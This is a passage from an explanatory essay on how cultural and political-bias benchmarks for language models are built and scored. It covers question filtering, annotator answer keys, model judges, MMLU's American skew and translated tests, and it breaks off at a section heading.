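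Humanity's Last Exam contains many errors. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) could confirm only 668 of the exam's questions as written. They corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) separately reports incorrect or physically impossible answers for 16 of 99 physics questions. The filter may not have caused all of these errors, since reviewers also find very hard questions difficult to check.

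Mistakes in cultural questions are easy to miss. A writer who believes a family habit is a national custom will see every chatbot get the question "wrong", and may conclude that the question captures something only insiders know.

Models' replies also influence what people write. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a workshop where a question passed if at most three of five models answered it correctly. After reading the models' replies, many contributors kept revising questions that had already passed, and sometimes changed their own answers. This can correct errors, but it also draws writers towards whatever those particular models get wrong.

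Questions chosen because one model finds them hard may be easier for other models. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took four existing tests, removed the items that were easy for a chosen model, and repeated this with 18 models. The ranking of models changed depending on which model served as the filter, and models built on the same base as the filter scored especially low. Annotators also disagreed on a larger share of the remaining items. Those models were small by today's standards, but recent ones behave similarly. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a legal exam from which researchers removed the items that one model could answer from the options alone. With the questions hidden, that model then scored 20.4% on the remaining items, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. Wei and colleagues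 checked SimpleQA for the same problem by testing Anthropic's models. The best of these answered 28.9% correctly, less than GPT-4o, so the questions were also hard for models that OpenAI didn't make.

### Country templates and encyclopedic facts

Branco and colleagues wrote their rules in response to two common ways of making cultural tests. One is to use country templates, as BLEnD does. A Spanish writer might ask for the most popular indoor sport in Spain, and the makers then translate the question and replace Spain with other countries. Branco and colleagues object that such questions lead to loose generalisations, such as what young Spaniards "usually" drink at nightclubs, on which people reasonably differ. They also think the answers tend to be clichés that tourists would recognise, as with a question about how Greeks celebrate New Year's Day. Changing the country can also produce nonsense.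 BLEnD includes a question about the main Thanksgiving dish in China, where people don't celebrate Thanksgiving. Uzor and colleagues found questions about Thanksgiving and Halloween in Northern Nigeria, where these holidays are also foreign.

BLEnD tried to prevent some of this by telling writers to avoid stereotypes, discarding questions that could apply to only one country, and letting people answer that a question did not apply to their culture. Branco and colleagues write that all but one of the earlier projects they reviewed presented no guidelines for annotators, but they are wrong about BLEnD. Still, the Thanksgiving questions show that the safeguards did not always work.

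The other common approach is to collect facts about a country under headings such as history, food and holidays. Branco and colleagues object that people do not regard every fact about their country as part of their culture. Portuguese people mostly live in buildings of three to seven floors, for example, but do not think of this as Portuguese culture. Using the same headings for every country also imposes an outsider's view of what matters. The names of people and places in such questions often reveal which culture the question is about, as in BertaQA, a test that includes questions on Basque culture.

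The guidelines for writing questions about Portugal contain 15 rules. Seven concern form, such as the requirement that a question be simple and have a short, factual answer. Another five are meant to secure an insider's point of view. Questions must be in the Portuguese of Portugal, be specific to its culture, avoid stereotypes and slang, rely on information at least three years old, and be answerable by anyone raised there. The last three rules are meant to separate models that suit Portugal from models that don't. A question should be one that chatbots get wrong, have a different answer in other Portuguese-speaking countries, and not mention Portugal. "Which Portuguese city is known as the 'Venice of Portugal'?" therefore fails, while "In what year did the republican revolution take place?" passes.

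### Tuguesice-PT and BLEnD-PT

Nine undergraduates aged 19 to 25 wrote the questions, working independently after a practice round. A separate team removed duplicates and enforced the rules, which left 327 questions. For comparison, Branco and colleagues made BLEnD-PT by machine-translating some of BLEnD's questions. The team that had checked Tuguesice-PT corrected the translations and supplied the answers for 232 questions about Portugal.

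They tested seven models on both sets. The most useful comparison is between Meta's general-purpose Llama models and the Gervásio models, which are Llama models with extra training on European Portuguese. Sabiá has extra training on Brazilian Portuguese. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with the question alone and then after an instruction to assume a Portuguese context.

| Model | Tuguesice-PT, question alone | Tuguesice-PT, context stated | BLEnD-PT, question alone | BLEnD-PT, context stated |
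|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.78 | 77.68 | 55.17 | 54.74 |
| Gervásio 70B | 39.76 | 60.86 | 51.72 | 53.45 |
| Llama 70B | 25.69 | 63.30 | 50.00 | 51.29 |
| Mistral 24B | 15.60 | 57.19 | 43.97 | 46.98 |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.31 | 38.53 | 41.81 | 42.67 |
| Llama 8B | 9.79 | 40.37 | 40.52 | 43.97 |
| Sabiá 7B | 7.95 | 27.83 | 19.83 | 31.03 |

When given only the question, Gervásio 70B leads Llama 70B by 14.07 points on Tuguesice-PT and by 1.72 points on BLEnD-PT. Branco and colleagues conclude that their rules make a test better at distinguishing specialised models from general ones. The smaller models' results give this conclusion much less support, since Gervásio 8B leads Llama 8B by 1.52 points on Tuguesice-PT (five questions out of 327) and 1.29 points on BLEnD-PT (three out of 232).

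The claim therefore depends on one pair of models. Their 14-point gap, or 46 questions, is too large to be plausibly due to chance, because the 95% margin of error is about 7 points if the questions and the two models' answers are treated as independent. The margin for BLEnD-PT is about 9 points, so the true gap on that test could be close to 11 points, which makes the contrast between the two tests less certain than it appears in the table.

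### Leaving the country unstated

Branco and colleagues call the added instruction an "oracle" because it supplies information that the question leaves out. The model must assume that it is a person born and raised in Portugal who speaks the Portuguese used there, and that the question is about Portugal. With the oracle, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 117 correct answers to 254 on Tuguesice-PT. On BLEnD-PT it went from 128 to 127, presumably because those questions already mention Portugal.

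Telling Gemini which country the questions were about corrected a net 137 of its 210 errors on Tuguesice-PT. About two-thirds of its errors therefore came from answering for another country, or for none in particular, rather than from a lack of knowledge about Portugal. The instruction also removed the Portuguese-trained models' lead. Llama 70B scored 63.30%, against 60.86% for Gervásio 70B, and Llama 8B moved slightly ahead of Gervásio 8B. This suggests that the extra training made the 70B model more likely to treat a question as being about Portugal, but did not add to its knowledge of the country.

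*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of gap in other languages. Pumpkins are mostly green in Japan, but GPT-4o replied "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and "green" when the question mentioned Japan. The paper also compares multiple-choice results for English prompts that stated the country and local-language prompts that did not. The difference was usually above 10 points and reached 68 for one small model in Bengali. Adding a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a city, sharply reduced the gap. People's messages often contain such words, so the gap may be smaller in everyday conversations than in a test that removes every clue. Stating the country also made the models' stories more alike and more stereotyped.

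To find out which country models assume when a question names none, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages, such as what the national emergency number is. In languages other than English, 50% of replies gave the answer that is correct for the United States. Because some other countries share that answer, it would be expected in 26% of replies if models favoured no country. Among countries with the same language, the models favoured those with more speakers.

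Silva, Gomes and Branco (2026) explain in *CLARIN-PT-LDB* that "What is the capital?" is a better test of cultural alignment than "What is the capital of Portugal?", which any capable model can answer. But the short question, asked in Portuguese, gives a model no good reason to choose Lisbon over Brasília. Brazil has about twenty times as many people as Portugal, so Brasília is the better guess if the model knows nothing else about the user, and asking which country the user means may be better still. Tuguesice-PT marks both replies wrong. That is reasonable for choosing a chatbot only for people in Portugal, but a model with a low score may still serve Portuguese speakers in general well.

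Branco and colleagues ran their test both with and without naming the country, which separates a model's default assumptions from its knowledge. They are right that a test cannot detect those assumptions if it always names the country. If the country is never named, a single score combines the assumptions with knowledge.

### Other explanations for the results

Branco and colleagues also cite the lower scores on Tuguesice-PT as evidence that it will remain useful for longer. But the scores were low partly because they had asked for questions that chatbots get wrong. This requirement may also have widened the gap between Gervásio and Llama. If writers kept questions that ChatGPT answered as if they were about Brazil or the United States, they selected the questions that most favour a model that assumes they are about Portugal. Llama was not one of the chatbots named for screening questions,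 but it may well share many of ChatGPT's default assumptions.

The choice of writers probably mattered as well. Students in their early twenties have only recently left school, and are likely to draw on what they learned there when they look for something everybody knows. Branco and colleagues deliberately left "Portuguese culture" undefined so that the writers would define it through their questions, but the guidelines included examples. Of the twelve different questions marked as good, five ask for a date or year and seven concern rulers, politics or the abolition of slavery. Two are about football and one is about food. Given what Parmar and colleagues found about examples, the finished test may favour the same kinds of question. Silva and colleagues list its topics, from politics to cuisine, but not how many questions each has.

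The two Portuguese tests differ in their topics, kinds of answer and writers, as well as in whether they name the country, so comparing them cannot show which of the 15 rules caused the different results. It would help to remove "Portugal" from the BLEnD-PT questions and run the same models again. If Gemini's score fell steeply and Gervásio 70B moved well ahead of Llama 70B, leaving out the country would explain most of the result, and the rules about insiders' knowledge and clichés would explain little of it.

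## How a few annotators decide the correct answer

Benchmark makers can check an encyclopedia for the date Portugal became a republic, but not for the time people in a region usually eat dinner. For questions like the one about dinner, they ask a few people from the region, often two to five, and merge their replies into an answer key.

### From replies to a key

Suppose five people from the same country answer the question "What time do families usually eat dinner?" Three say seven o'clock and two say nine. A model's score on this question depends on how the benchmark combines their answers.

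| Rule for the key | Model replies "seven" | Model replies "nine" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the most common answer counts | 1 | 0 |
| Any annotator's answer counts | 1 | 1 |
| Credit equals the share of annotators | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| At least four of five must agree | question dropped | question dropped |

Under the first rule, the key lists "seven o'clock", just as it would if all five people had agreed, so nobody who uses it can tell that two people gave a different answer. If those two came from the south, where everyone eats late, the key records a northern custom as a national one.

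Three votes out of five are also weak evidence of what most people do. If 60% of the country eats at seven and 40% at nine, five people chosen at random will produce a majority for nine about 32% of the time. With 25 people, the chance falls to 15%. But benchmark makers rarely choose people at random, and five residents of one southern town might all say nine. The answer key would then be wrong for most of the country, and the unanimous vote would make it look especially reliable.

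Sometimes no label wins a majority. Thellmann and colleagues had three annotators label the kind of local knowledge, if any, that each of 500 items required. All three chose different labels for 23 items, which the researchers left out of the counts. That is a small number, but leaving out ties removes the items that people found hardest to classify.

### How BLEnD's makers built its key

BLEnD covers 16 countries and regions in 13 languages. Myung and colleagues asked at least two people from each place to write questions on food, sports, family, education, holidays and leisure, and working life. After filtering, they had 500 questions to ask about every place.

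The researchers recruited native speakers who had spent more than half their lives in the place they were answering questions about, although they could not fully meet this condition for North Korea. They found most of these people on Prolific, but recruited five people directly for each of eight places, including Algeria, Ethiopia and South Korea. Five people typically answered each question, and each person could give up to three short answers.

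When someone replied "I don't know", the team discarded the reply and collected another. This happened about once per question on average, ranging from 0.42 times in South Korea to 1.91 in Northern Nigeria. Discarding these replies is sensible if the aim is to find the local answer, but the answer key doesn't show that many residents didn't know it.

One or two reviewers per country then merged different wordings of the same answer, such as "sleep" and "go to bed", and removed replies from annotators who had misread the question. A reviewer can have more influence than any single annotator. If two people answer "porridge", one answers "rice porridge" and two answer "bread", porridge and bread tie unless the reviewer merges the two porridge answers.

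In BLEnD, the most common answer to a question received 3.16 of the five votes on average. The invented 3–2 split is therefore close to typical, though the other votes may be spread over several answers. If the answer key had contained only the most common answer, about 63% of the annotators' own answers would have matched it.

BLEnD's short-answer questions avoid this problem by accepting any answer that an annotator gave. Its multiple-choice questions count only the most popular answer as correct and take the wrong options from other countries. The multiple-choice set also lacks the most disputed questions, because Myung and colleagues dropped those on which a country's annotators all gave different answers. Even so, average scores by country on the two formats, both in English, had a correlation of 0.98, so the choice of rule made little difference to which countries the models of 2024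 seemed to know best. But both formats rely on the same annotators, so this result cannot show whether those annotators were typical of their countries.

Myung and colleagues warn that the answers may not fully represent any country, although a table of scores labelled "Ethiopia" or "Mexico" can easily give the impression that they do. The five annotators sometimes came from the same locality, and most of the language experts who helped build the benchmark were academics proficient in English, the team's working language.

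### Why anthropologists object

AlKhamissi and colleagues argue that treating a few annotators as representative of a country hides differences of class, gender, generation and religion. They find this fault in 16 of the benchmarks they examined, including BLEnD. They also object to treating each country as a single culture, since borders enclose many ethnic and linguistic groups and divide others. An academic in Addis Ababa might know what students eat on their birthdays but not whether farmers in the south celebrate birthdays.

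A larger and more varied sample would answer part of this objection, but not AlKhamissi and colleagues' further complaint that a majority vote treats disagreement as noise, when arguing about what is proper is part of a culture. If a survey of 10,000 people found that 60% of the invented country eats at seven, an answer key based on the majority would still mark the other 40% wrong. The researchers criticise several tests of moral judgement for this, including Social Chemistry 101, whose makers collected varied explanations from annotators but trained models on the most common answers.

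This second complaint is more serious for some questions than for others. If three annotators say that the national emergency number is 112 and two say 110, somebody is probably mistaken. If they disagree about whether a son should live with his parents after marriage, all five may be describing their own communities accurately.

### Disagreement within a country

*Common to Whom?* (2026) applied BLEnD's country-level approach within India, with a separate answer key for each of five regions. It accepted an answer in a region only if at least four of five participants there agreed, the same threshold that CulturalBench uses. Of 611 questions, 515 met the threshold in at least one region. The questions could have produced 3,055 regional answers but produced only 1,630, so in nearly half of the cases, fewer than four of the five participants in a region agreed.

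Some of those failures are due to chance. If three-quarters of a region follow a custom, a random sample of five residents will include fewer than four who follow it about 37% of the time. The measured difference between regions also depends on how strictly researchers compare answers. If people in one region said they wore silk for celebrations and people in another said silk and cotton, the study counted this as a disagreement. A looser rule would have made India look more uniform.

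People can disagree about manners as sharply as they do about customs. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), native Arabic speakers rated how culturally appropriate models' replies were on a scale from 1 to 5. In each of the 50 most disputed cases, at least one person gave a 1 and another gave a 5. Averaging such ratings gives a middling score that may match nobody's opinion. The researchers chose these cases for their disagreement, so the cases show how deep it can be but not how common it is.

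Agreement figures need careful reading, because they often describe whether annotators thought an item was well made. In *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), two native speakers from each country checked every item. On nine yes-or-no checks of validity, they agreed 92.7% to 98.1% of the time on average. Their agreement on how culturally sensitive an item was came to only 0.50 on a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance:

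κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It can be low even when raw agreement is high. If two people each approve 95% of items, they will agree on 90.5% by chance. If they actually agree on 92%, kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.16. *XL-SafetyBench* therefore reports plain percentages for its yes-or-no checks.

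*RegioZH* (2026), a test of regional varieties of Chinese, reports substantial agreement among its reviewers, but this agreement was about whether to keep, revise or remove each item. Its makers also told annotators to check local expressions in dictionaries, news articles and online encyclopedias. These checks catch errors, but people who consult the same dictionary will agree more often than people who rely on how their neighbours talk.

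Few of these studies can show which differences between people matter. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), four annotators from American, EU and Eastern European backgrounds and different generations scored debate statements on dimensions of cultural values. The study treats their differing scores as equally valid perspectives, but four people are too few to separate the effects of age, country and personal temperament.

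### Keeping agreement without hiding disagreement

Benchmark makers have good reason to require some agreement among annotators. A lone annotator may have misread the question or may be describing one family's habit. If every reply counted as correct, a model would rarely be wrong and its score would mean little. Customs are also shared, so it is fair to check whether several people recognise one. These reasons justify leaving some answers out of the key, but they don't justify discarding the record of who gave them.

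The simplest remedy is to accept several answers, as BLEnD's short-answer format already does. But this makes scores harder to compare across countries, because a question with six accepted answers is easier than one with two. Adding annotators usually adds accepted answers, so models would score higher on a country with twenty annotators than on one with five, even if their answers were no better.

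Makers can also publish the number of votes for each answer, as BLEnD does, so other researchers can apply a different rule or set aside the closest splits. Researchers could also ask a model to estimate what share of people eat at seven and compare its estimate with the votes. That comparison would require many more annotators, because with only five, each vote changes the share by 20 percentage points.

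AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend recording annotators' backgrounds and reasons too, and allowing more than one "ground truth" where communities disagree. In the dinner example, the annotators' home regions would show that the split was between north and south, and the makers could write a question for each. But each further division requires more annotators. Five regions, two age groups and two religions make 20 groups, which would take 100 annotators at five per group. AlKhamissi and colleagues also point out that broad demographic labels hide differences within each group, so a key for "young southern Christians" would be open to the same objection on a smaller scale.

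### When the wording carries a viewpoint

The writer of a question about values can influence the answer before any annotator sees the question. "Is it acceptable to put an elderly parent in a care home?" suggests that the children decide, while "May an elderly parent choose to live in a care home?" suggests that the parent does. If the only options are yes and no, an annotator who thinks the family should decide together has to accept one of these framings, and the answer key will record their response as a vote for that framing.

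In *WorldView-Bench*, Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed options hide such views. They wrote 175 open questions and measured how evenly a model's replies covered different cultural perspectives. Ordinary replies scored 13%, while replies written jointly by several copies of a model, each assigned a cultural perspective, scored 94%. Open questions remove the bias in the options, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a good reply. Here, both the score and the multi-model system came from multiplexity, a theory of worldviews. The increase is therefore good evidence that the system followed the theory, but weak evidence that people from those cultures would find its replies fairer.

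### The political-bias tests of late 2025

In October and November 2025, two leading AI companies published tests of political bias that focused on American disputes. Fortune (2025) linked the publication of Anthropic's test to the Trump administration's campaign against what it called "woke AI", which may help explain this focus.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics taken from the platforms of the main US parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. OpenAI does not name the question writers. The company also wrote reference answers based on its own rules for how ChatGPT should behave, and GPT-5 scored the tested models' replies for faults such as expressing personal political opinions.

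The mild versions also contain assumptions. The "conservative neutral" question on immigration asks about the biggest costs of "an open US border with Mexico", but many Americans would deny that the border is open. The "liberal neutral" question asks why conservatives oppose immigrants coming from the south, but many conservatives would reply that they oppose only illegal immigration. OpenAI found that charged liberal questions drew more bias from its models than charged conservative ones did. The models may be at fault, or the liberal questions may have had stronger wording. Having people from both parties rate the questions would help settle this. OpenAI has held feedback sessions with users and civil society groups across the political spectrum, but hearing their views on ChatGPT is different from having them write the questions.

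Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help, such as a persuasive essay, from opposing political positions. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judges whether one reply is better than the other. Anthropic's online repository, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, credits the test to seven people, including Judy Hanwen Shen, Ruth Appel and Esin Durmus. It describes the topics as ones that commonly arise in US politics, but does not list who wrote which requests.

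Claude Opus 4.1 treated both sides equally in 95% of pairs, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic acknowledges that the test mainly covers current American debates and gives every topic the same weight, regardless of how much the public cares about it. The pairs also cover only two sides. In a country where every large party supports public health insurance, giving equal help to the two American positions could mean giving half the space to a view that no large party holds.

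The choice of judge affected the results less than the choice of topics might have. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But most pairs were even-handed, so much of the models' agreement would be expected by chance, and their kappa was only 0.55. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one reply was polite but didn't do what the user asked.

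### Political tests since then

Anthropic has kept its approach. *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* gives April 2026 scores of 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 95% for Opus 4.7. By October, Anthropic was reporting 99% for its 5.5 models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). That site, which is run by software, ran its own test of 36 prompt pairs, and an outside model judged two of the Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. With scores this close to the maximum, the test can no longer show much about how the newest Claude models differ.

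Outside researchers have added tests that use other disputes and other kinds of request. In *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026), researchers in Sweden gave six models 77 writing tasks on 107 issues from Swedish politics. They compared the resulting 148,000 texts with Swedish parties' positions in that autumn's election campaign. Most models were near the middle of the Swedish spectrum, and GPT's texts were mostly neutral. Grok differed clearly on migration, crime and gender.

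A test that forbade neutral answers gave very different results. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports on a study by the design studio Convovo, which asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 American races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI replied that the study used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

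The earlier Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness on Anthropic's test. The versions and topics differ, so the wording cannot explain the whole contrast. But a model can write equally good essays for both parties and still prefer one when forced to choose. A single figure for "political bias" doesn't show which of these a test measured.

Another possibility is to let the public judge the answers. Harrison (2025) describes research by Andrew Hall of Stanford and two colleagues in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in models' replies on contentious topics. This approach doesn't rely on the judgment of the companies or their models, but the participants and the disputes were again American.

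### Models as judges of culture

Paying local people to read thousands of long replies is expensive, so researchers increasingly ask models to evaluate them. *JuICE* (2026) tested how well this works for stories, ideas and advice set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. Two native speakers and two models each marked passages that seemed wrong in 1,050 replies. The researchers kept an error only if every person who checked it agreed, which left 7,470 errors.

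They then scored ten models against this key. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the errors, and 46% of the passages it marked were in the key. Its F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.51 out of 1. No model caught more than 48% of the errors that the human annotators had found themselves.

Models were better at detecting false facts than details that merely feel wrong to a local reader. One Indonesian story described jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesians associate it with funerals and ceremonies. Subtler errors like this made up 46.5% of the errors people found, but only 24.0% of those GPT-5.1 found. The models did better when given definitions and examples of such errors.

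The need for agreement also affects these figures, because the key counted a model's mark as a mistake if only one of the two local annotators considered the passage wrong. Some of the models' apparent false alarms may therefore be passages that part of the population would consider wrong. The researchers recruited mainly through universities and Prolific, and older or rural readers might have marked different passages. This weakens the evidence that the models raised false alarms, but not the finding that they missed more than half of what the annotators agreed was wrong.

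Using several models does not necessarily give a more reliable verdict. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) had models look for features such as synchronised singing in ethnographic texts. Agreement between pairs of models averaged a kappa of 0.23, compared with 0.57 between human coders. The gap was widest for the features that people found easiest to identify.

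*Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when two groups each agree among themselves but not with each other. Five American and five Chinese annotators rated 626 generated images of food, fashion and architecture on a scale from 1 to 5. The questions were about taste, such as the quality of convenience-store food, which many Americans look down on and many Chinese people consider fresh and reliable. Agreement within each group was high (0.86 for the Americans and 0.74 for the Chinese, where 1 is perfect agreement). The correlation between the groups was slightly negative, at −0.12.

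Six models then rated the same images. Their ratings differed from the Americans' by 1.37 points on average and from the Chinese annotators' by 1.03. This was mainly because the models rarely gave a 1 or a 2, even to images the Americans disliked. Lee and colleagues had deliberately included many images that would divide the groups, and the Chinese annotators usually gave the higher ratings. A set of images that the Americans liked more could have reversed the result. Telling a model to answer as an American helped only partly, and whether its developer was American or Chinese made little difference.

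Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a model's agreement with each group separately. If American annotators rate an image 2 and Chinese annotators rate it 4, the average is 3, and a model that rates it 3 will appear to agree perfectly with the annotators. Separate scores would show that the model is one point away from each group.

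## How the choice of questions changes scores and rankings

A benchmark score is a weighted average. If topic t makes up a share sₜ of the items and a model answers a fraction aₜ of them correctly, then for n topics

score = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₙaₙ

A model's overall score depends on its accuracy on questions about each culture and on the share of questions the writers chose to devote to that culture. Two benchmarks can therefore give the same model very different scores even if neither contains a mistake.

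### When a different mix reverses the order

Suppose model X correctly answers 90% of questions about American law and 50% of questions about Kenyan law, while model Y answers 75% and 70% correctly.

| Share of items on American law | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 74% |
| 57% | 73% | 73% |
| 40% | 66% | 72% |

If model X leads model Y by 15 points on questions about American law and trails by 20 on questions about Kenyan law, X wins by eight points on a benchmark that is 80% American and 20% Kenyan, but loses by six when the American share is 40%. The models tie when that share is 20 / (15 + 20), or about 57%. Moving 10% of the benchmark's questions from American to Kenyan law shifts the result by 3.5 points in Y's favour.

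The formula also limits how much a small topic can affect the gap between two models' scores. Colombian founding dates make up 2.7% of SimpleQA, so even if one model knew all of them and another knew none, they would add only 2.7 points to the gap. That could change which model ranks higher if their scores are nearly equal, but not if they are ten points apart.

If X led on both kinds of law, changing the mix of the two would change the size of its lead but could not put Y ahead. This holds only if the mix of questions within each topic stays the same. A model can lead on history as a whole but trail on Polish history, so including more Polish questions under "history" could still reverse the order.

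### Countries that most models find easier

Language models answer questions about some countries much more accurately than questions about others. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) describes LatamQA, a set of more than 26,000 multiple-choice questions that researchers in France and Chile made from Wikipedia articles. The same Latin American countries were easier for most of the models they tested, and the models did better on the culture of Spain than on that of Latin America. A Spanish-language test with half its questions about Spain would probably produce higher scores than one that divided its questions among countries by their number of Spanish speakers, because most Spanish speakers live in Latin America.

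The choice of questions can raise scores without changing the ranking. If models X and Y both score 20 points higher on questions about Spain than on questions about Mexico, the gap between them is the same for any mix of the two. The mix can change their order only if one model is better on Spain and the other on Mexico.

### Which places MMLU asks about

Singh and colleagues' study of MMLU is the best-known attempt to measure a benchmark's cultural bias and how that bias affects rankings. Their 200 professional and volunteer annotators marked the questions that required local knowledge and tagged the culture or region each one concerned.

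The annotators found that 792 of the 2,850 sampled items (28%) required knowledge of geography, a culture or a dialect. Of these, 54.7% required only geographical knowledge, 32.7% only cultural knowledge and 0.5% only knowledge of a dialect. The rest required more than one kind.

Among the items that required cultural knowledge, 86.5% concerned Western culture, 4% South Asian culture, and just over 1% each Latin American and African culture. The United States accounted for 73.9% of the Western items. Among the items that required geographical knowledge, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. These percentages exclude items with several tags of the same kind.

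The percentages describe parts of the sample and are easy to mistake for shares of MMLU. Singh and colleagues themselves write at one point that 28% of the questions require knowledge of Western cultures, but that figure includes all kinds of local knowledge. About 530 of the 2,850 questions required geographical knowledge, so questions tied to North America or Europe make up roughly 16% of the sample. Questions tied to Western culture make up roughly 11%, and some questions are in both groups.

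The 28% figure also depends on the annotators' judgement. They disagreed more about Moral Scenarios, which relies on American moral standards, than about any other subject, yet every sampled item from it counted as culturally specific.

### How far the rankings moved

Singh and colleagues tested 14 models, from open models with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each language, they ranked the models on the whole sample, on its 2,058 culturally agnostic items and on its 792 culturally specific ones. An average of 3.4 models ranked differently on the agnostic items than on the whole sample, and an average of 5.7 ranked differently on the specific items.

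Most of these changes were small. The models' moves added up to an average of 3.7 places on the agnostic items and 7.3 on the specific ones, so a model that moved usually moved by one place. The largest moves were four or five places, in languages such as Malagasy and Shona. On the specific items, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B fell three places in French, German and Spanish, while Cohere's Aya Expanse and Command R models tended to rise. Cohere's research lab led the study.

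Singh and colleagues conclude that cultural knowledge has a significant effect on rankings. But the specific items would have moved the rankings more even if the labels meant nothing, because they are the smaller part of the sample:

whole-sample score = 0.722 × agnostic score + 0.278 × specific score

A model's score on the 792 specific items is therefore always 2.6 times as far from its whole-sample score as its score on the 2,058 agnostic items is. A random split into groups of the same sizes would produce the same ratio. Assigning the labels at random many times and counting the rank changes each time would show how many of the 5.7 rank changes to expect by chance.

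The two groups of items also cover different subjects. The humanities make up 55.8% of the specific items and 10.1% of the agnostic ones, while science, technology and mathematics make up 2.9% of the specific items and 45.0% of the agnostic ones. A model that is unusually good at mathematics will therefore tend to rank lower on the specific items than on the agnostic ones, regardless of how much it knows about the United States.

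Surprisingly, models scored higher on the items requiring local knowledge. The large open models averaged 66.8% on them and 61.6% on the agnostic items. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the difference in subjects, because the models are strong in the humanities and social sciences. On their smaller test, which had 200 items of each kind per language, models did worse on the items requiring local knowledge.

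Thellmann and colleagues found much less movement when they ranked 29 models on the same two kinds of item in translated versions of MMLU. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, was between 0.91 and 0.94, depending on the language. With 29 models there are 406 pairs, so the two rankings differed on only about 12 to 18 of them. The rankings were similar partly because the models ranged from under 2 billion to over 70 billion parameters, and almost any set of questions will separate models that differ so much. Together, the two studies suggest that MMLU's American slant can change the order of closely matched models but rarely puts a weak model ahead of a strong one.

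### What translation carries over

A translated MMLU keeps its questions on American law, so a company could raise its model's Yoruba score by teaching the model more about the United States, without teaching it anything more about Nigeria. Better translators would not change this, because they are supposed to preserve each question's meaning.

Translation quality can also change scores. Human reviewers for Global MMLU, which covers 42 languages, changed 36.9% of the machine-translated samples they checked. On the culturally specific items in French, models generally scored higher with the human translations, but in Yoruba, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored much higher with the machine translations. Singh and colleagues suggest that models learn languages like Yoruba largely from machine-translated text, so the test's mistakes may resemble those in the training data. If so, a higher Yoruba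 score could partly measure how well a model handles poorly translated text.

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MuBench*, tried to remove cultural problems during translation. They used GPT-4o to produce versions of twelve existing benchmarks, including MMLU, in 61 languages, and to flag translated items that no longer suited the culture of the new language, for example because the correct answer might be different there. If GPT-4o flagged an item in one language, they removed it from all of them.

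GPT-4o flagged 18,058 of the 873,946 translated MMLU items, or 2.1%, far below the 28% that Singh and colleagues' annotators found, probably mainly because the two teams were looking for different things. MMLU's accounting item about American commercial law requires local knowledge, but its answer is just as correct in Swahili as in English, so it could easily pass GPT-4o's check. The check can catch an answer key that is wrong for some cultures, but it does not correct a choice of topics that favours one country.

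Models also overlook cultural assumptions that a question doesn't state. Thellmann and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on MMLU items that people had already labelled, and it identified only 61.7% of the culturally specific ones. During development, it repeatedly missed questions that assumed an American setting without naming the country. It identified 96.2% of the culturally specific items in tests written in the Nordic and Baltic countries, where the local references were presumably more obvious.

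Removing an item from every language keeps the sets parallel. GPT-4o averaged 70.0% on MuBench's version of MMLU, 2.3 points below its English score, and Han and colleagues can attribute that gap to language because the questions are the same. But the rule removes more items as the number of languages grows. If GPT-4o independently flagged a random 1% of items in each of 61 languages, 46% of the items would be removed. The actual flags overlapped, and MMLU lost 12% of its items, including those that Han and colleagues removed for poor translation. They did not replace the lost items with questions about other places, so the test is less American but still isn't about the lives of people in the 61 language communities.

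### When a translated test can replace a local one

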